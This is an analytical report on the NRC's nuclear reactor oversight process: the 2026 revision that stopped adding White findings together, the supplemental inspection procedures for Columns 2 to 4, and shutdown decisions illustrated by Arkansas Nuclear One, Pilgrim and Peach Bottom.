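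The table shows which column the same Whites would have put a plant in under each set of rules. It assumes that the Whites are open at the same time and that the licensee did not identify them itself.

| Open Whites | Before December 2015 | December 2015 to May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in one cornerstone | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| Three in one cornerstone | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
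| Two in each of two reactor safety cornerstones | Column 4 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| Three in each of two cornerstones | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 2 |

The last row shows the largest effect of the 2026 change. Six Whites would previously have put a plant in the column where the NRC considers orders, but now they put it in the column for the mildest problems. If all six are findings that the licensee identified itself, the plant is in Column 1.

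In the same revision the NRC changed its description of White from "low-to-moderate" significance to "low", and of Yellow from "substantial" to "moderate". Because the meanings of both the column and the official wording have changed, comparing a plant's record across these dates requires comparing the findings themselves.

### The decision to stop adding up Whites

As Executive Director for Operations, Gavrilas (2025) proposed the change to the Commission on 5 June 2025 in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the agency to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

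The paper proposed to stop counting Whites that licensees identified themselves, to encourage them to look for problems before a safety system was needed. It also proposed to stop adding the remaining Whites together. Gavrilas argued that a White represents a particular, fairly low level of risk and should lead to a matching response each time, as a Green does. The Column 2 inspection could already cover several Whites at once. The broader Column 3 inspection used more staff time, which the NRC could spend elsewhere.

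Gavrilas also said this was closer to what the designers of the process had envisioned. That is doubtful, because the NRC's rules before December 2015 added Whites together once a plant had just two.

The main evidence was that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. The staff had reviewed the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that licensees had identified about 20 per cent of the Whites themselves. The estimate was rough because inspection reports did not always make clear who had identified the problem.

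Gavrilas acknowledged the risks. Exempting some Whites could mask a decline, and staff might spend time arguing with licensees over who had found a problem. If Whites no longer counted together, a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 longer than it should. The NRC would also not assess whether a poor safety culture had contributed to those problems, as it does in a Column 3 inspection. The proposed remedies were clearer guidance, a separate inspection of whether employees felt free to raise concerns, and deviations from the Action Matrix where a plant needed more oversight.

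The last remedy is weaker than the rule it replaces. Under the old rule, a plant with three Whites in one area got the Column 3 response unless managers used a deviation to do less. The default response is now weaker, and managers need a deviation to exceed it.

The Commission approved both proposals in a memorandum of 26 January 2026. All five commissioners supported the exemption for Whites that the licensee identified, and the Commission told staff in the memorandum to define that category clearly. The commissioners split three to two over adding up the other Whites.

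Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, voted against. He considered three Whites in one performance area a sign of decline that called for more oversight. He argued that the lack of any such case since 2015 might mean the process was working as intended.

Ten years without a case do not prove either side right. Licensees may have worked harder to avoid a third White, as Crowell's argument implies. But findings above Green averaged only about eight a year nationwide, so three at one plant at the same time would have been rare anyway. The Commission had also made such cases less likely by raising the threshold at the end of 2015, and the NRC made them less likely still in 2023 by allowing findings to close sooner. The same evidence weakens the argument from efficiency, because abolishing a route to Column 3 that no plant had taken in ten years would save very few inspections.

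*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* supported matching inspections to risk but called it premature to give up the threshold of three Whites. Once the NRC stopped counting Whites that licensees had identified, fewer would count toward the threshold, and reaching three might then be a good indicator of degraded performance. Further changes to the screening of findings were also coming, and Marzano wanted the Commission to consider their combined effect first.

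This position was better supported, because waiting would have done little harm. King sent the Commission the proposals for the new "more than minor" screen and fewer inspections on 6 February 2026, 11 days after the decision. By August the NRC had also made it harder for some radiation findings to be rated above Green.

Nieh gave the fullest reasons of the three commissioners in favour. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Nieh (2025), who was chairman by the time the NRC issued the decision, wrote that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program". He trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline and raise it with the licensee's managers, and saw the inspections of how licensees find and fix their own problems as a further safeguard. Wright (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved the change in general terms, as a way to streamline oversight without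 compromising safety. Weaver approved the whole paper, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026).

Nieh was right that the Action Matrix responds to problems that have already occurred. But the Commission had also told the designers to make assessments more timely so the NRC could identify declining performance early, and several Whites at once are one of the few early signs the matrix could capture. One of his safeguards has also since weakened. In 2023 the Commission refused to let the team inspections of licensees' corrective action programs go from every two years to every three, but they now take place every three years, with smaller teams.

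Gavrilas's paper itself contained evidence that small problems can matter in combination. The NRC labels findings by cross-cutting area, such as human performance, and identifies a "theme" when a site accumulates enough of them in a year. An earlier NRC review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to move out of Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to a serious accident. Most of the findings behind these themes must have been Green, given how few findings were any other color. This is a reason to doubt that each low-significance finding should be treated in isolation, though it does not prove that three Whites predict a decline.

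Themes do not affect a plant's column. For a theme, a site needs 20 findings in human performance or 12 in finding and fixing problems. These thresholds have probably become harder to reach, because the new screen is likely to reduce the number of Green findings. The January memorandum told staff to re-examine the thresholds or propose another objective test, but the May 2026 chapter kept both numbers.

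### What became of the "repetitive" route into Column 4

Column 4 is still named "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone", but the criteria for "multiple" and "repetitive" no longer exist. In the 2023 edition, a plant could enter the column through several Yellows, one Red, two degraded cornerstones at once, or a "repetitive" degraded cornerstone. The repetitive criterion dealt with plants that did not improve. It applied when a cornerstone had stayed degraded for more than five consecutive quarters while the plant had at least one White beyond the results that had degraded the cornerstone, so a Yellow and a White were enough.

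The 2026 edition lists only several Yellows or one Red as routes into Column 4. The NRC also deleted the definition of a repetitive degraded cornerstone and the guidance on applying it. One instruction remains, in the section on quarterly reviews. When a plant reaches a repetitive degraded cornerstone, regional staff should send a letter after the plant enters the sixth quarter and apply the Column 4 response. This is most likely an editing mistake, because the term is no longer defined and neither the entry rules nor the Action Matrix includes this route. A licensee placed in Column 4 on this basis would have good grounds to object.

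The Commission did not clearly explain the deletion in its decision. Gavrilas had written that the entry criteria for Column 4 "would remain unchanged", and described them as several Yellows or one Red without mentioning the other two routes. The commissioners voted to stop Whites in Column 2 from adding up to a Column 3 placement. A plant with a Yellow and a White was already in Column 3, and it moved to Column 4 because of how long it took to recover.

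Under the 2023 rules, a plant that kept a Yellow and a White open for two years would have moved to Column 4 in the sixth quarter. Such a plant now stays in Column 3 as long as the problems remain open, unless it receives another Yellow or a Red, or the NRC judges its performance unacceptable.

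## Responding to decline in Columns 2, 3 and 4

A plant's column determines how closely the NRC examines it and the seniority of the officials who deal with the company. In Columns 2 and 3, the agency mainly inspects the licensee's own analysis of what went wrong. In Column 4, it also does its own examination of the plant, records the company's commitments in a formal letter and considers stronger measures. The reactor normally keeps running throughout, so the NRC needs early evidence about whether it should. At Arkansas Nuclear One and at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, which each spent more than three years in Column 4, much of that evidence took months to arrive.

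### Column 2: reviewing the licensee's explanation

The NRC expects a licensee in Column 2 to enter each White problem in its corrective action program and work out the cause. If several White problems fall in one cornerstone, the licensee should also look for shared causes. Inspectors then review the work under procedure 95001, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026).

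Inspectors do not have to repeat the licensee's analysis, but they must do more than confirm that it exists. They check whether it found a root cause. A cause counts as a root cause only if the problem would not have happened without it, the problem will not recur once it is removed, and the licensee can realistically remove it. Common mistakes include naming a broken rule as the cause or restating the problem in different words. Inspectors should also scrutinize fixes that consist only of new procedures or training, which the NRC considers overused.

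The licensee has to establish how far the problem extends. Suppose a valve failed because its motor was too weak, and the motor was too weak because an engineering guide contained an error. The "extent of condition" is whether other valves have weak motors. The "extent of cause" is whether poor preparation of guides has led to errors elsewhere.

A licensee can pass this inspection before finishing its repairs. Inspectors check the completed work, review the plans and dates for the rest, and return later to see whether the licensee did it. The NRC tightened its tracking of these promises in response to a 2019 audit by its inspector general. Passing closes the White, so a plant can return to Column 1 before all the work is done.

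After the inspection, a branch chief or division director discusses the problems with the licensee, sometimes just by telephone. The Action Matrix provides for no sanction in Column 2 beyond the inspection.

The NRC's guidance is least detailed for plants with the most Whites. The NRC estimates 16 to 40 hours of inspection for one White and 80 to 120 for two. It gives no estimate for three or more, although a plant now stays in Column 2 however many Whites it has. The instruction to look for common weaknesses also refers to two Whites in the same cornerstone.

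### Column 3: independent checks and safety culture

After a Yellow, the licensee must also ask whether its safety culture caused or significantly contributed to the problem. Safety culture means the values and behaviour that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety. Under the NRC's procedure 95002, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), inspectors do some of this investigation themselves. In the valve example, they would test a sample of other motors and read other engineering guides.

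If inspectors find that a weak safety culture contributed to the decline and that the licensee missed this, the NRC may request an independent safety culture assessment. The assessors must be qualified and have no responsibility for the areas they assess, but they can still work for the company, either at its headquarters or at another of its plants.

The head of the NRC's regional office, or a deputy, then meets the company's senior managers. The meeting is public except on security matters. The regional office also considers one extra team inspection of the corrective action program within two years. The NRC estimates the regular version at 64 to 81 hours. If a plant stays in Column 3 for three years, the Commission may invite the company to explain itself. As in Column 2, the Action Matrix lists no sanction beyond the supplemental inspection.

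The NRC estimates 200 hours for procedure 95002 but warns that the figure may vary greatly. The 2021 version, still listed as current in the manual's contents in late August (NRC 2026), suggests a broad inspection for multiple issues and a more focused one for a single Yellow. The focused inspection will probably become normal now that several Whites no longer together put a reactor in Column 3.

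Procedure 95002 also lets a risk analyst estimate the combined risk of problems that existed at the same time. Procedure 95001, the Column 2 inspection, has no such step, so even if a plant had several overlapping Whites, the inspection would not require anyone to estimate their combined risk.

### How the three inspections compare

Procedure 95003, used in Column 4, is much broader than the procedures for Columns 2 and 3. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022) covers design, maintenance, procedures, staffing, management systems and safety culture.

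| | 95001 (Column 2) | 95002 (Column 3) | 95003 (Column 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that the licensee understands its White problems and is fixing them | Do the same for a Yellow, and check independently how far the problem extends | Decide whether the plant may keep running, and find out how deep and widespread the decline is |
| Scope | The licensee's analysis and corrective actions | Also a sample of related equipment and procedures, and whether safety culture contributed | Every main aspect of each performance area in decline, the licensee's management systems and its safety culture |
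| NRC's estimate | 16 to 40 hours for one White, 80 to 120 for two | 200 hours | 3,000 hours in the planning budget |

The Column 4 budget is about one and a half times the hours of a year's baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site, and is added to that baseline. The largest items are design and security, at 360 hours each. Actual hours depend on the site, since a plant with only reactor safety problems may not need the full security or radiation reviews.

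Most of the team must come from other regions or headquarters. This brings a fresh perspective and reduces the risk that inspectors will defend their own earlier judgements. The team also reviews whether the NRC noticed the decline and responded properly, but the agency does not publish that part of the report.

### What happens in Column 4

The licensee has to write an improvement plan and analyse the causes of its problems separately and together. The NRC also expects it to commission a third-party safety culture assessment. The assessors must come from outside the licensee's organisation, so staff from a sister plant no longer qualify.

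Since the licensee chooses the third-party assessors, NRC specialists examine how the assessors reached their conclusions. The specialists read samples of interview notes, check the survey statistics and look for groups that the assessors left out or that rarely responded. The NRC does not conduct surveys, so it fills gaps with its own interviews, focus groups and observation. If the assessors' work is sound, the specialists can concentrate on what the licensee is doing about the results. If the specialists have little confidence in the work, the NRC may carry out a full assessment itself.

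The licensee's senior managers are expected to meet the Commission within six months of the plant entering Column 4 to explain their plans, though the commissioners can agree to a later date. The Executive Director for Operations or a deputy also meets them in public after the inspection.

At a minimum, the regional office must then issue a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do. The NRC requires the letter to identify the actions that will justify moving the plant out of Column 4, in terms "as clear and objective as possible". If the licensee refused to do what it had agreed to, the NRC would have to issue an order to compel it.

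The other measures are optional:

- A demand for information makes the licensee answer questions that help the NRC decide whether to issue an order.
- A letter under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations requires written answers under oath, which the agency uses to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence.
- An order can impose specific changes or shut the plant down.

Staff can use any of these before the inspection is finished. Under the manual, the regional office should consider each one whenever significant new information appears, but the manual sets no threshold for how bad that information must be. So although the rules specify in advance what evidence puts a plant in Column 4 and what inspection follows, they leave the choice between a letter and a shutdown largely to judgement.

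### Getting early evidence on whether to keep running

The NRC normally begins the full inspection only after the licensee has completed its root cause analysis and third-party assessment and says it is ready. This makes sense for judging a recovery plan, but it gives the licensee some control over the timing. A poorly run plant may also need longer to get ready than a well-run one.

Procedure 95003 deals with this by splitting the inspection into phases. Entry into Column 4 generally calls for a prompt interim inspection, in which a smaller team assesses whether the plant can acceptably keep running and whether the NRC or the licensee needs to act before the full inspection. The team might sample a few safety systems or check whether the corrective action program is catching serious problems.

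The NRC can skip this step if recent inspections have already answered the question, or if the licensee is ready for the full inspection unusually quickly. It is more likely to skip it for a plant that declined gradually, since inspectors should already know that plant's problems. The NRC has much less information when a plant with a good record suddenly receives a Red finding.

The agency added guidance on timing in December 2015, after an independent assessment of the oversight process recommended clearer expectations. But the procedure still sets no deadline for the interim inspection.

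When the whole team takes part, it usually spends two weeks at the plant, one or two weeks away and a final week back on site. Risk analysts can assess the combined effect of findings that overlapped in time, but they should not add up the risks of faults that existed at different times, because this would exaggerate the danger at any one moment.

### Why a plant stays in Column 4 after its findings close

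In Columns 2 and 3, passing the inspection is normally enough to move a plant back. A plant in Column 4 stays there until inspectors have verified the actions in the confirmatory action letter, even if the licensee has passed the inspection and closed every finding. The NRC notes on its public website when a plant is being held in Column 4 for this reason.

A company can repair a pump much faster than it can change how hundreds of people work. The manual says real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters, and it tells regional offices to look for signs that a plant is improving. New events should not reveal similar weaknesses, inspections should show progress in the main problem areas, and the improvement program should have produced sustained results. A plant enters Column 4 based on a count of colours, but officials must use more judgement to decide whether the company has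 changed and the plant can leave.

Once the NRC closes the letter, the plant moves to whichever column its remaining results indicate. This can be Column 1, so a plant can go from the most intensive oversight of an operating reactor to the least in one step.

To make that drop more gradual, the region can keep some extra oversight for up to two years. It can hold annual public meetings, send senior managers to review progress and use up to 200 more hours of inspection. The manual is inconsistent about when the two years begin. One passage counts from the closure of the original findings and another from the plant's exit from Column 4. Under the first passage, a plant that spends 18 months completing the actions in its letter after its findings close would have only six months of extra oversight left.

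### Deviations

When the prescribed response does not fit a plant, the regional office can request a deviation, which can make the response stronger or weaker. The office must explain in a memorandum what the Action Matrix requires, what it wants to do instead, and why. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation must agree before the request goes to the Executive Director, who informs the Commission of each approval. The NRC publishes the memorandum and then considers whether the case means the rules should change.

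In 2004, for example, the Executive Director approved stronger oversight for Salem and Hope Creek, neighbouring plants in New Jersey with the same licensee. The NRC was concerned about the work environment there, including whether employees felt able to raise safety concerns and how managers handled them. No cornerstone specifically covers such problems, so the plants' colours did not trigger the response that staff wanted. Salem was one of the plants that the NRC had been too slow to put on its old watch list, and this time the agency acted without waiting for the problem to result in a Yellow or Red. The extra oversight continued until 2006.

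The example shows why a ladder based on measurable results needs some way to respond to other evidence. It also shows the weakness of relying on deviations. The plant gets the normal response unless somebody in the regional office notices the problem, decides that response is inadequate and persuades two senior officials.

Counting deviations would understate how much discretion the NRC uses. Staff do not need a deviation to expand an inspection when a licensee is not taking the expected action, to choose among the optional measures in Column 4, or to give a plant extra attention after it leaves that column.

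### Arkansas Nuclear One: two Yellow findings

Entergy, which also ran Pilgrim, operates the two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One. The plant's first Yellow finding came from the fatal generator accident of March 2013, which also cut off Unit 1's off-site power and caused Unit 2 to trip. The second, in January 2015, was for gaps in flood barriers meant to protect safety equipment. In March 2015 the NRC moved both reactors to Column 4.

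The full inspection team arrived in January 2016, about ten months later. It concluded that the plant could continue to operate safely but that the decline had organisational causes. Entergy had cut staffing across its plants in 2007 without reducing the work at Arkansas to match, and the effects grew worse when more employees left between 2012 and 2014. The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter in June 2016, and the plant left Column 4 in June 2018.

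The evidence favoured letting the reactors run in March 2015 for two reasons. First, both Yellow findings measured risk from past conditions. The heavy lift was over, and Entergy was sealing the gaps in the flood barriers. A shutdown would not have undone either problem. Second, the findings did not show that the plant's other safety systems were unreliable.

But they did raise the question of what else Entergy had missed, especially since the flood barriers had been defective for years. The NRC did not have the results of its broadest inspection until 2016. The agency was reasonable to keep the plant open given what it knew about the equipment, but it was slow to test whether the underlying weaknesses went further. An early inspection phase, like the one it used at Pilgrim, would have reduced that uncertainty sooner.

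### Pilgrim: repeated White results

Pilgrim, a single reactor on Cape Cod Bay, reached Column 4 without a Yellow or Red result in this period. According to the NRC, a high number of unplanned trips in 2013 turned two of its performance indicators White and put it in Column 3. In January 2015 inspectors reported that Entergy had not adequately evaluated the problems, so both Whites stayed open. A safety relief valve, which releases excess pressure from the reactor, failed the same month, and in September the NRC issued a third White for the failure. Pilgrim had by then been in Column 3 for more than five quarters, so the NRC moved it to Column 4 under the repetitive rule in force at the time.

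The dates below come mainly from the NRC's *Pilgrim, Column 4 Activities, Inspections, and Other Milestones* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2015 | The NRC issues the third White and moves Pilgrim to Column 4 |
| 29 February 2016 | Report on Phase A, the first check on whether Pilgrim may keep running |
| 18 May 2016 | Report on Phase B, a review of the corrective action program |
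| 10 May 2017 | Report on Phase C, the full team inspection |
| 2 August 2017 | Confirmatory action letter |
| February 2018 to January 2019 | Reports on five follow-up inspections |
| 4 March 2019 | The NRC closes the letter and returns Pilgrim to Column 1 |
| 31 May 2019 | Entergy permanently shuts the reactor down |

Phases A and B were small, with three inspectors from the NRC's regional office for each. In Phase A, the NRC reviewed parts of the corrective action program to decide whether continued operation was acceptable. The trade news service ExchangeMonitor reported that the NRC concluded from Phase A that the plant was operating safely. Phase B again produced only Green findings, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Maintains Pilgrim is Operating Safely* (2016).

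Phase C used a team of about 20. In December 2016 an internal email from the team leader was accidentally made public. It gave preliminary impressions from the first week on site, including that the plant seemed overwhelmed by just trying to run the station. The final report was milder. It listed seven non-cited violations, two other findings, one violation at the lowest severity level in traditional enforcement, and a further problem that might be graded above Green. That problem was probably the emergency diesel generator fault that the NRC eventually graded Green, as CapeCod.com reported in *NRC Issues "Green" Inspection Finding to Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant*.

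The region's administrator, Daniel Dorman, told Entergy in May 2017 that Pilgrim's programs "adequately support nuclear safety" and that the plant should stay in Column 4, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up*. Two months earlier, he had warned that the NRC could still move the plant to Column 5 and order a shutdown, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Pilgrim to Remain in NRC Column 4* (2017).

Staff gave their reasoning in a presentation that June, NRC (2017). Pilgrim had not had multiple "escalated", or more serious, violations. Inspections indicated that Entergy was running and maintaining the plant adequately within its approved design. Pilgrim also had no pattern of failing to deal effectively with earlier safety-significant problems. These points correspond to the manual's three examples of unacceptable performance, so the staff were explaining why Pilgrim did not belong in Column 5.

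The first two points fit the inspection record, but the last is much less convincing. Pilgrim was in Column 4 partly because Entergy had not adequately evaluated its earlier trips. The relief valve finding was also about Entergy failing to deal with a similar valve problem in 2013. The same presentation described "continued gaps" in safety culture and in how workers followed procedures. Technicians had worked on the wrong equipment and disabled a safety pump. Operators had accidentally drained a large volume of water into the torus, a pool beneath the reactor.

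Letting Pilgrim run was still defensible. Three rounds of inspection had found many small failings but no confirmed hazard rated above Green, and the first two rounds had reviewed the corrective action program. The evidence on the equipment's condition was stronger than the evidence on Entergy's ability to correct its own mistakes. It supported continued operation under close watch better than it supported the staff's claim that there was no pattern.

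The NRC was slower to set the terms of recovery, issuing its confirmatory action letter 23 months after Pilgrim entered Column 4. The letter covered safety culture, human performance, procedures, engineering and several other areas, and the NRC (2017) promised quarterly inspections to verify progress. Entergy committed to 156 actions. In August 2018 it told the agency it wanted to change or clarify 14 of them, according to the NRC's *Revision to Confirmatory Action Letter* (2018). The two sides could revise the terms by correspondence, which shows how far the letter depended on their continuing agreement.

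Entergy also had less to gain from long-term improvements than most licensees. It had told the NRC in November 2015, ten weeks after the plant entered Column 4, that it would close Pilgrim by June 2019. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Cites Four Violations at Pilgrim* (2016) reported that the reasons were economic. Entergy still completed the recovery. In its *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight*, a company official said the work had involved "thousands of hours" of extra reviews and inspections over two years. The reactor then ran for less than three months before closing, which was too short to show whether the improvements would have lasted.

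Under the rules in force since May 2026, Pilgrim's three Whites would put it in Column 2. The NRC would check Entergy's analysis under procedure 95001, and a branch chief could discuss the results by telephone. No rule would require a third-party safety culture assessment, a Commission meeting or a confirmatory action letter. Phases A to C produced no finding above Green, which gives some support to the view that the old response was out of proportion to the risk. But the NRC also learned much more from the extra inspections about Entergy's repeated failure to fix its problems, and staff would now need a deviation to inspect a similar plant as extensively.

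## Ordering a plant to stop and allowing it to restart

Anyone with a list of a plant's open results can work out whether it belongs in Column 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the Action Matrix, but no combination of colours puts a plant in Column 5. A plant moves there only if senior NRC managers decide that they no longer trust the licensee to protect the public. Under the matrix, the agency must then order the plant to shut down.

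The NRC does not appear to have placed any plant in Column 5 since the process began in April 2000, so evidence on how it makes such decisions has to come from three other cases. It ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987. In 2001 it drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse but never issued it. In 2011 it took control of the restart of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which was already shut down.

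### The test for Column 5

A plant belongs in Column 5 if the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee "can or will" run it in a way that protects the public. The wording covers a company that is trying but is not competent, and also one that is competent but does not take safety seriously. The NRC's manual chapter gives three examples of what unacceptable performance may include:

- The licensee has committed multiple escalated violations of its licence, its technical specifications, the regulations or an order.
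- The NRC has lost confidence that the licensee can maintain and operate the plant within its design basis, meaning the conditions that its safety systems are built to handle. Staff might have found several serious departures from the design, caused by bad modifications, missing design records or a corrective action program that does not work.
- The licensee's managers have repeatedly failed to deal with significant concerns, so the problems keep coming back.

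None of these examples includes a number, so managers have to decide how many violations are "multiple" and how many repeated failures make a pattern. The manual is also inconsistent about what the examples are for. In one passage, they only illustrate what might count as unacceptable performance, so managers could agree that a plant fits one and still leave it in Column 4. In another, they are "criteria", and the NRC issues a shutdown order to a plant that meets one. When NRC staff explained in 2017 why Pilgrim could keep running, they addressed all three examples, which suggests that they treat the list as almost a test.

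According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), the designers of the process looked for objective criteria but found it too difficult to identify reliable measures. They concluded that the decision "must remain a subjective decision by senior Agency management". They hoped the colours and examples would at least make the decision easier for licensees and the public to understand.

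A count of colours would not work here because a colour measures how much danger a past failing created, whereas Column 5 depends on a prediction about the company. A licensee might get a Red finding for one serious mistake that it has since corrected thoroughly. Another might have few findings because its managers discourage workers from reporting problems. The second company may be more dangerous to leave in charge of a reactor, despite its better record.

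At every quarterly review, NRC managers have to consider whether to declare the performance of each Column 4 plant unacceptable (Column 5). The NRC expects plants to pass through Column 4 first, but it could move one straight from Column 1 to Column 5 if inspectors discovered that the company had falsified its safety tests for years.

A shutdown order suspends the licensee's authority to run the reactor. Under the NRC's rules of procedure, the order must state the violations or other facts behind it and the licensee's right to respond and demand a hearing. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee can ask to have the immediate effect lifted on the ground that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error, but it must comply while it waits for a decision. The order can also list what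 the licensee must do before restarting the reactor.

After the order, the licensee's senior managers meet the Executive Director for Operations or a deputy, and then the Commission, to discuss what has to change. The NRC also expects a third-party assessment of the plant's safety culture, as it does for plants in Column 4.

### Plants A to E

A plant with serious problems can be shut down without being in Column 5. The manual chapter illustrates the possibilities with five hypothetical plants, all already in Column 4.

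| Plant | Who stops the reactor | What the NRC does | Type of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | Carries out the Column 4 inspection and issues a confirmatory action letter | Normal, in Column 4 |
| B | The licensee | The same as for Plant A | Normal, in Column 4 |
| C | The licensee | Issues a confirmatory action letter and decides that the plant needs separate oversight | IMC 0350 process |
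| D | The licensee | Judges performance unacceptable and issues a shutdown order anyway | Column 5 and IMC 0350 process |
| E | The NRC | Judges performance unacceptable and orders the running plant to shut down | Column 5 and IMC 0350 process |

The IMC 0350 process is named after the NRC manual chapter that governs it, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). An NRC panel takes over from the normal assessment programme and decides what the licensee must do before restart. NRC managers can use the process if the plant is in Column 4 or 5 or has had a significant operational event. The plant must also be shut down, or the licensee must have committed to shut it down, and a letter or order must prevent a restart.

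Plants B and C could look identical from outside. Managers choose between normal and separate oversight by asking how far the licensee has investigated its problems, how much it still has to discover and how long the shutdown will last. A licensee that understands what went wrong and has a sensible plan can stay under normal oversight, but the panel is more appropriate for one that is still finding new problems.

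Although Plant D is already shut, an order to shut down matters because it legally takes the restart decision away from the company. It also records the NRC's judgment that the company's performance is unacceptable. The Action Matrix table has a sixth column for the IMC 0350 process, but a plant listed there is not necessarily in a worse state than one in Column 4. NRC managers review each quarter whether a plant in the sixth column should also be in Column 5.

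A licensee therefore has reason to shut a plant before the NRC orders it to, because doing so avoids the formal judgement and lets the licensee keep more influence over what happens next. The head of the NRC branch responsible for operating reactor programmes described the usual sequence to GAO in 1987. The agency would first talk to the company. If that failed, it could issue a "show cause" order, which required the company to explain why the plant should not be shut. Companies had shut plants down at that point, without waiting for an order to do so.

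The small number of shutdown orders therefore understates the NRC's influence. GAO counted only five operating plants that the agency had shut down in the previous 25 years. But GAO also examined five plants with long records of serious safety problems and found that the NRC had not sent any of them a show cause order, and that safety incidents or the companies' own decisions had led to the shutdowns. At Rancho Seco in California, the NRC had known for years that the power supply to an important control system was unreliable, and its staff had made 22 recommendations about it in about 1979. The company had not carried them out when the power failed in December 1985, and it did most of the work only after the incident had shut the plant.

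### Stops that do not depend on the Action Matrix

Most reactor shutdowns are unrelated to Column 5. The fastest are automatic trips. If a measurement such as power or pressure crosses a set limit, the reactor's protection system inserts the control rods and ends the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand. After either kind of trip, the licensee investigates and normally restarts without asking the NRC's permission.

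Other shutdowns follow from the technical specifications in the plant's licence. These list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs, and how long the licensee may operate without it. Many licences, for example, have allowed 72 hours to repair one of two emergency diesel generators. If the repair isn't finished in time, the licensee must shut the reactor down by a further deadline. This rule applies regardless of whether the licensee was at fault or what colour the failure would get. The licensee can ask the NRC for temporary relief if it thinks a shutdown would bring no safety benefit, but it must do so before time runs out.

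The NRC can also act after an accident or other significant event. The plant will often have shut down already, so the agency's main decision is whether to keep it shut down. It can use a confirmatory action letter to record the licensee's agreement not to restart, or impose the same condition by order. An event can therefore put even a plant with an excellent record into the IMC 0350 process.

Automatic trips and licence limits work well as fixed rules because they depend on direct measurements, such as pressure or the hours a generator has been out of service. A mistaken stop also usually loses the company days of output rather than months. Column 5, by contrast, concerns the competence and honesty of an organisation, and the shutdown that follows may last for years.

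### Peach Bottom: an order within a week

On 24 March 1987, an NRC regional office heard that control room operators had been sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant run by Philadelphia Electric Company. According to *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency established that operators or supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. Managers at several levels either knew and tolerated it or should have known. On 31 March, the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

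According to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the agency issued the order before the investigation was finished, after investigators had confirmed the allegations early on. Besides sleeping, operators had played video games, read material unrelated to their work and at times left the control room area unattended.

The order took effect immediately. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission gave its title as "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause". The NRC's Executive Director for Operations issued it, so stopping the plant did not require a Commission vote. At a Commission briefing that September, the NRC explained that the order cited not only the sleeping operators but also managers' continuing failure to deal effectively with problems the agency had already identified. This closely resembles the third example of unacceptable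 performance in today's manual. The legal test was also similar, since GAO reported that the NRC had concluded it lacked reasonable assurance of safe operation.

The NRC took seven days to act on the tip, but had tolerated the company's wider problems for much longer. The shutdown order is entry 30 in the NRC's chronology of enforcement at Peach Bottom. Earlier entries include a $200,000 penalty in June 1986, after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence during a startup, and another penalty in February 1987 over the firing of an employee who had engaged in legally protected activity. GAO also mentioned that an NRC inspector once saw a worker asleep in a control room and the agency did not order a shutdown.

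The Action Matrix would have been poorly suited to this case. Nobody reported that the sleeping operators had disabled any equipment, so a risk analyst would have had to estimate how badly they might have handled an accident that never happened. Under the screening rules in force since May 2026, a failing that causes no disturbance and disables no equipment may even count as minor. The NRC could pursue wilful misconduct through traditional enforcement, but a violation handled only that way does not change a plant's column in the matrix. Even if the sleeping had led to a finding above Green, settling the colour could have taken months.

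The plant had another sleeping scandal 20 years later, among its security guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* pointed out that the NRC issued a White finding in February 2008 but did not fine the company or order either reactor to reduce power. The group thought this response very weak, though it recognised that in 1987 operators had made a deliberate practice of sleeping on duty and managers had tolerated it. The later case also involved guards rather than the people controlling the reactors. These differences weaken the contrast as evidence that the NRC was inconsistent.

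### How the NRC came to write restart criteria

Philadelphia Electric could not restart either reactor until the NRC approved a detailed recovery plan. When a congressional committee asked how the agency would judge the company's progress, Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, answered that the NRC determined the necessary corrective actions for each plant shut for safety reasons. So the NRC was setting the requirements for Peach Bottom as it went.

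The changes had to extend well beyond the control room. The NRC noted in its *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) that neither the company's line managers nor its quality assurance programme had identified conditions that threatened safety. The NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The agency had never before imposed civil penalties on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

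In April 1989, just over two years after the shutdown, the Commission voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. The company still had to complete a checklist of technical items, with NRC inspectors watching, before it could bring the plant to full power. This would take several months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

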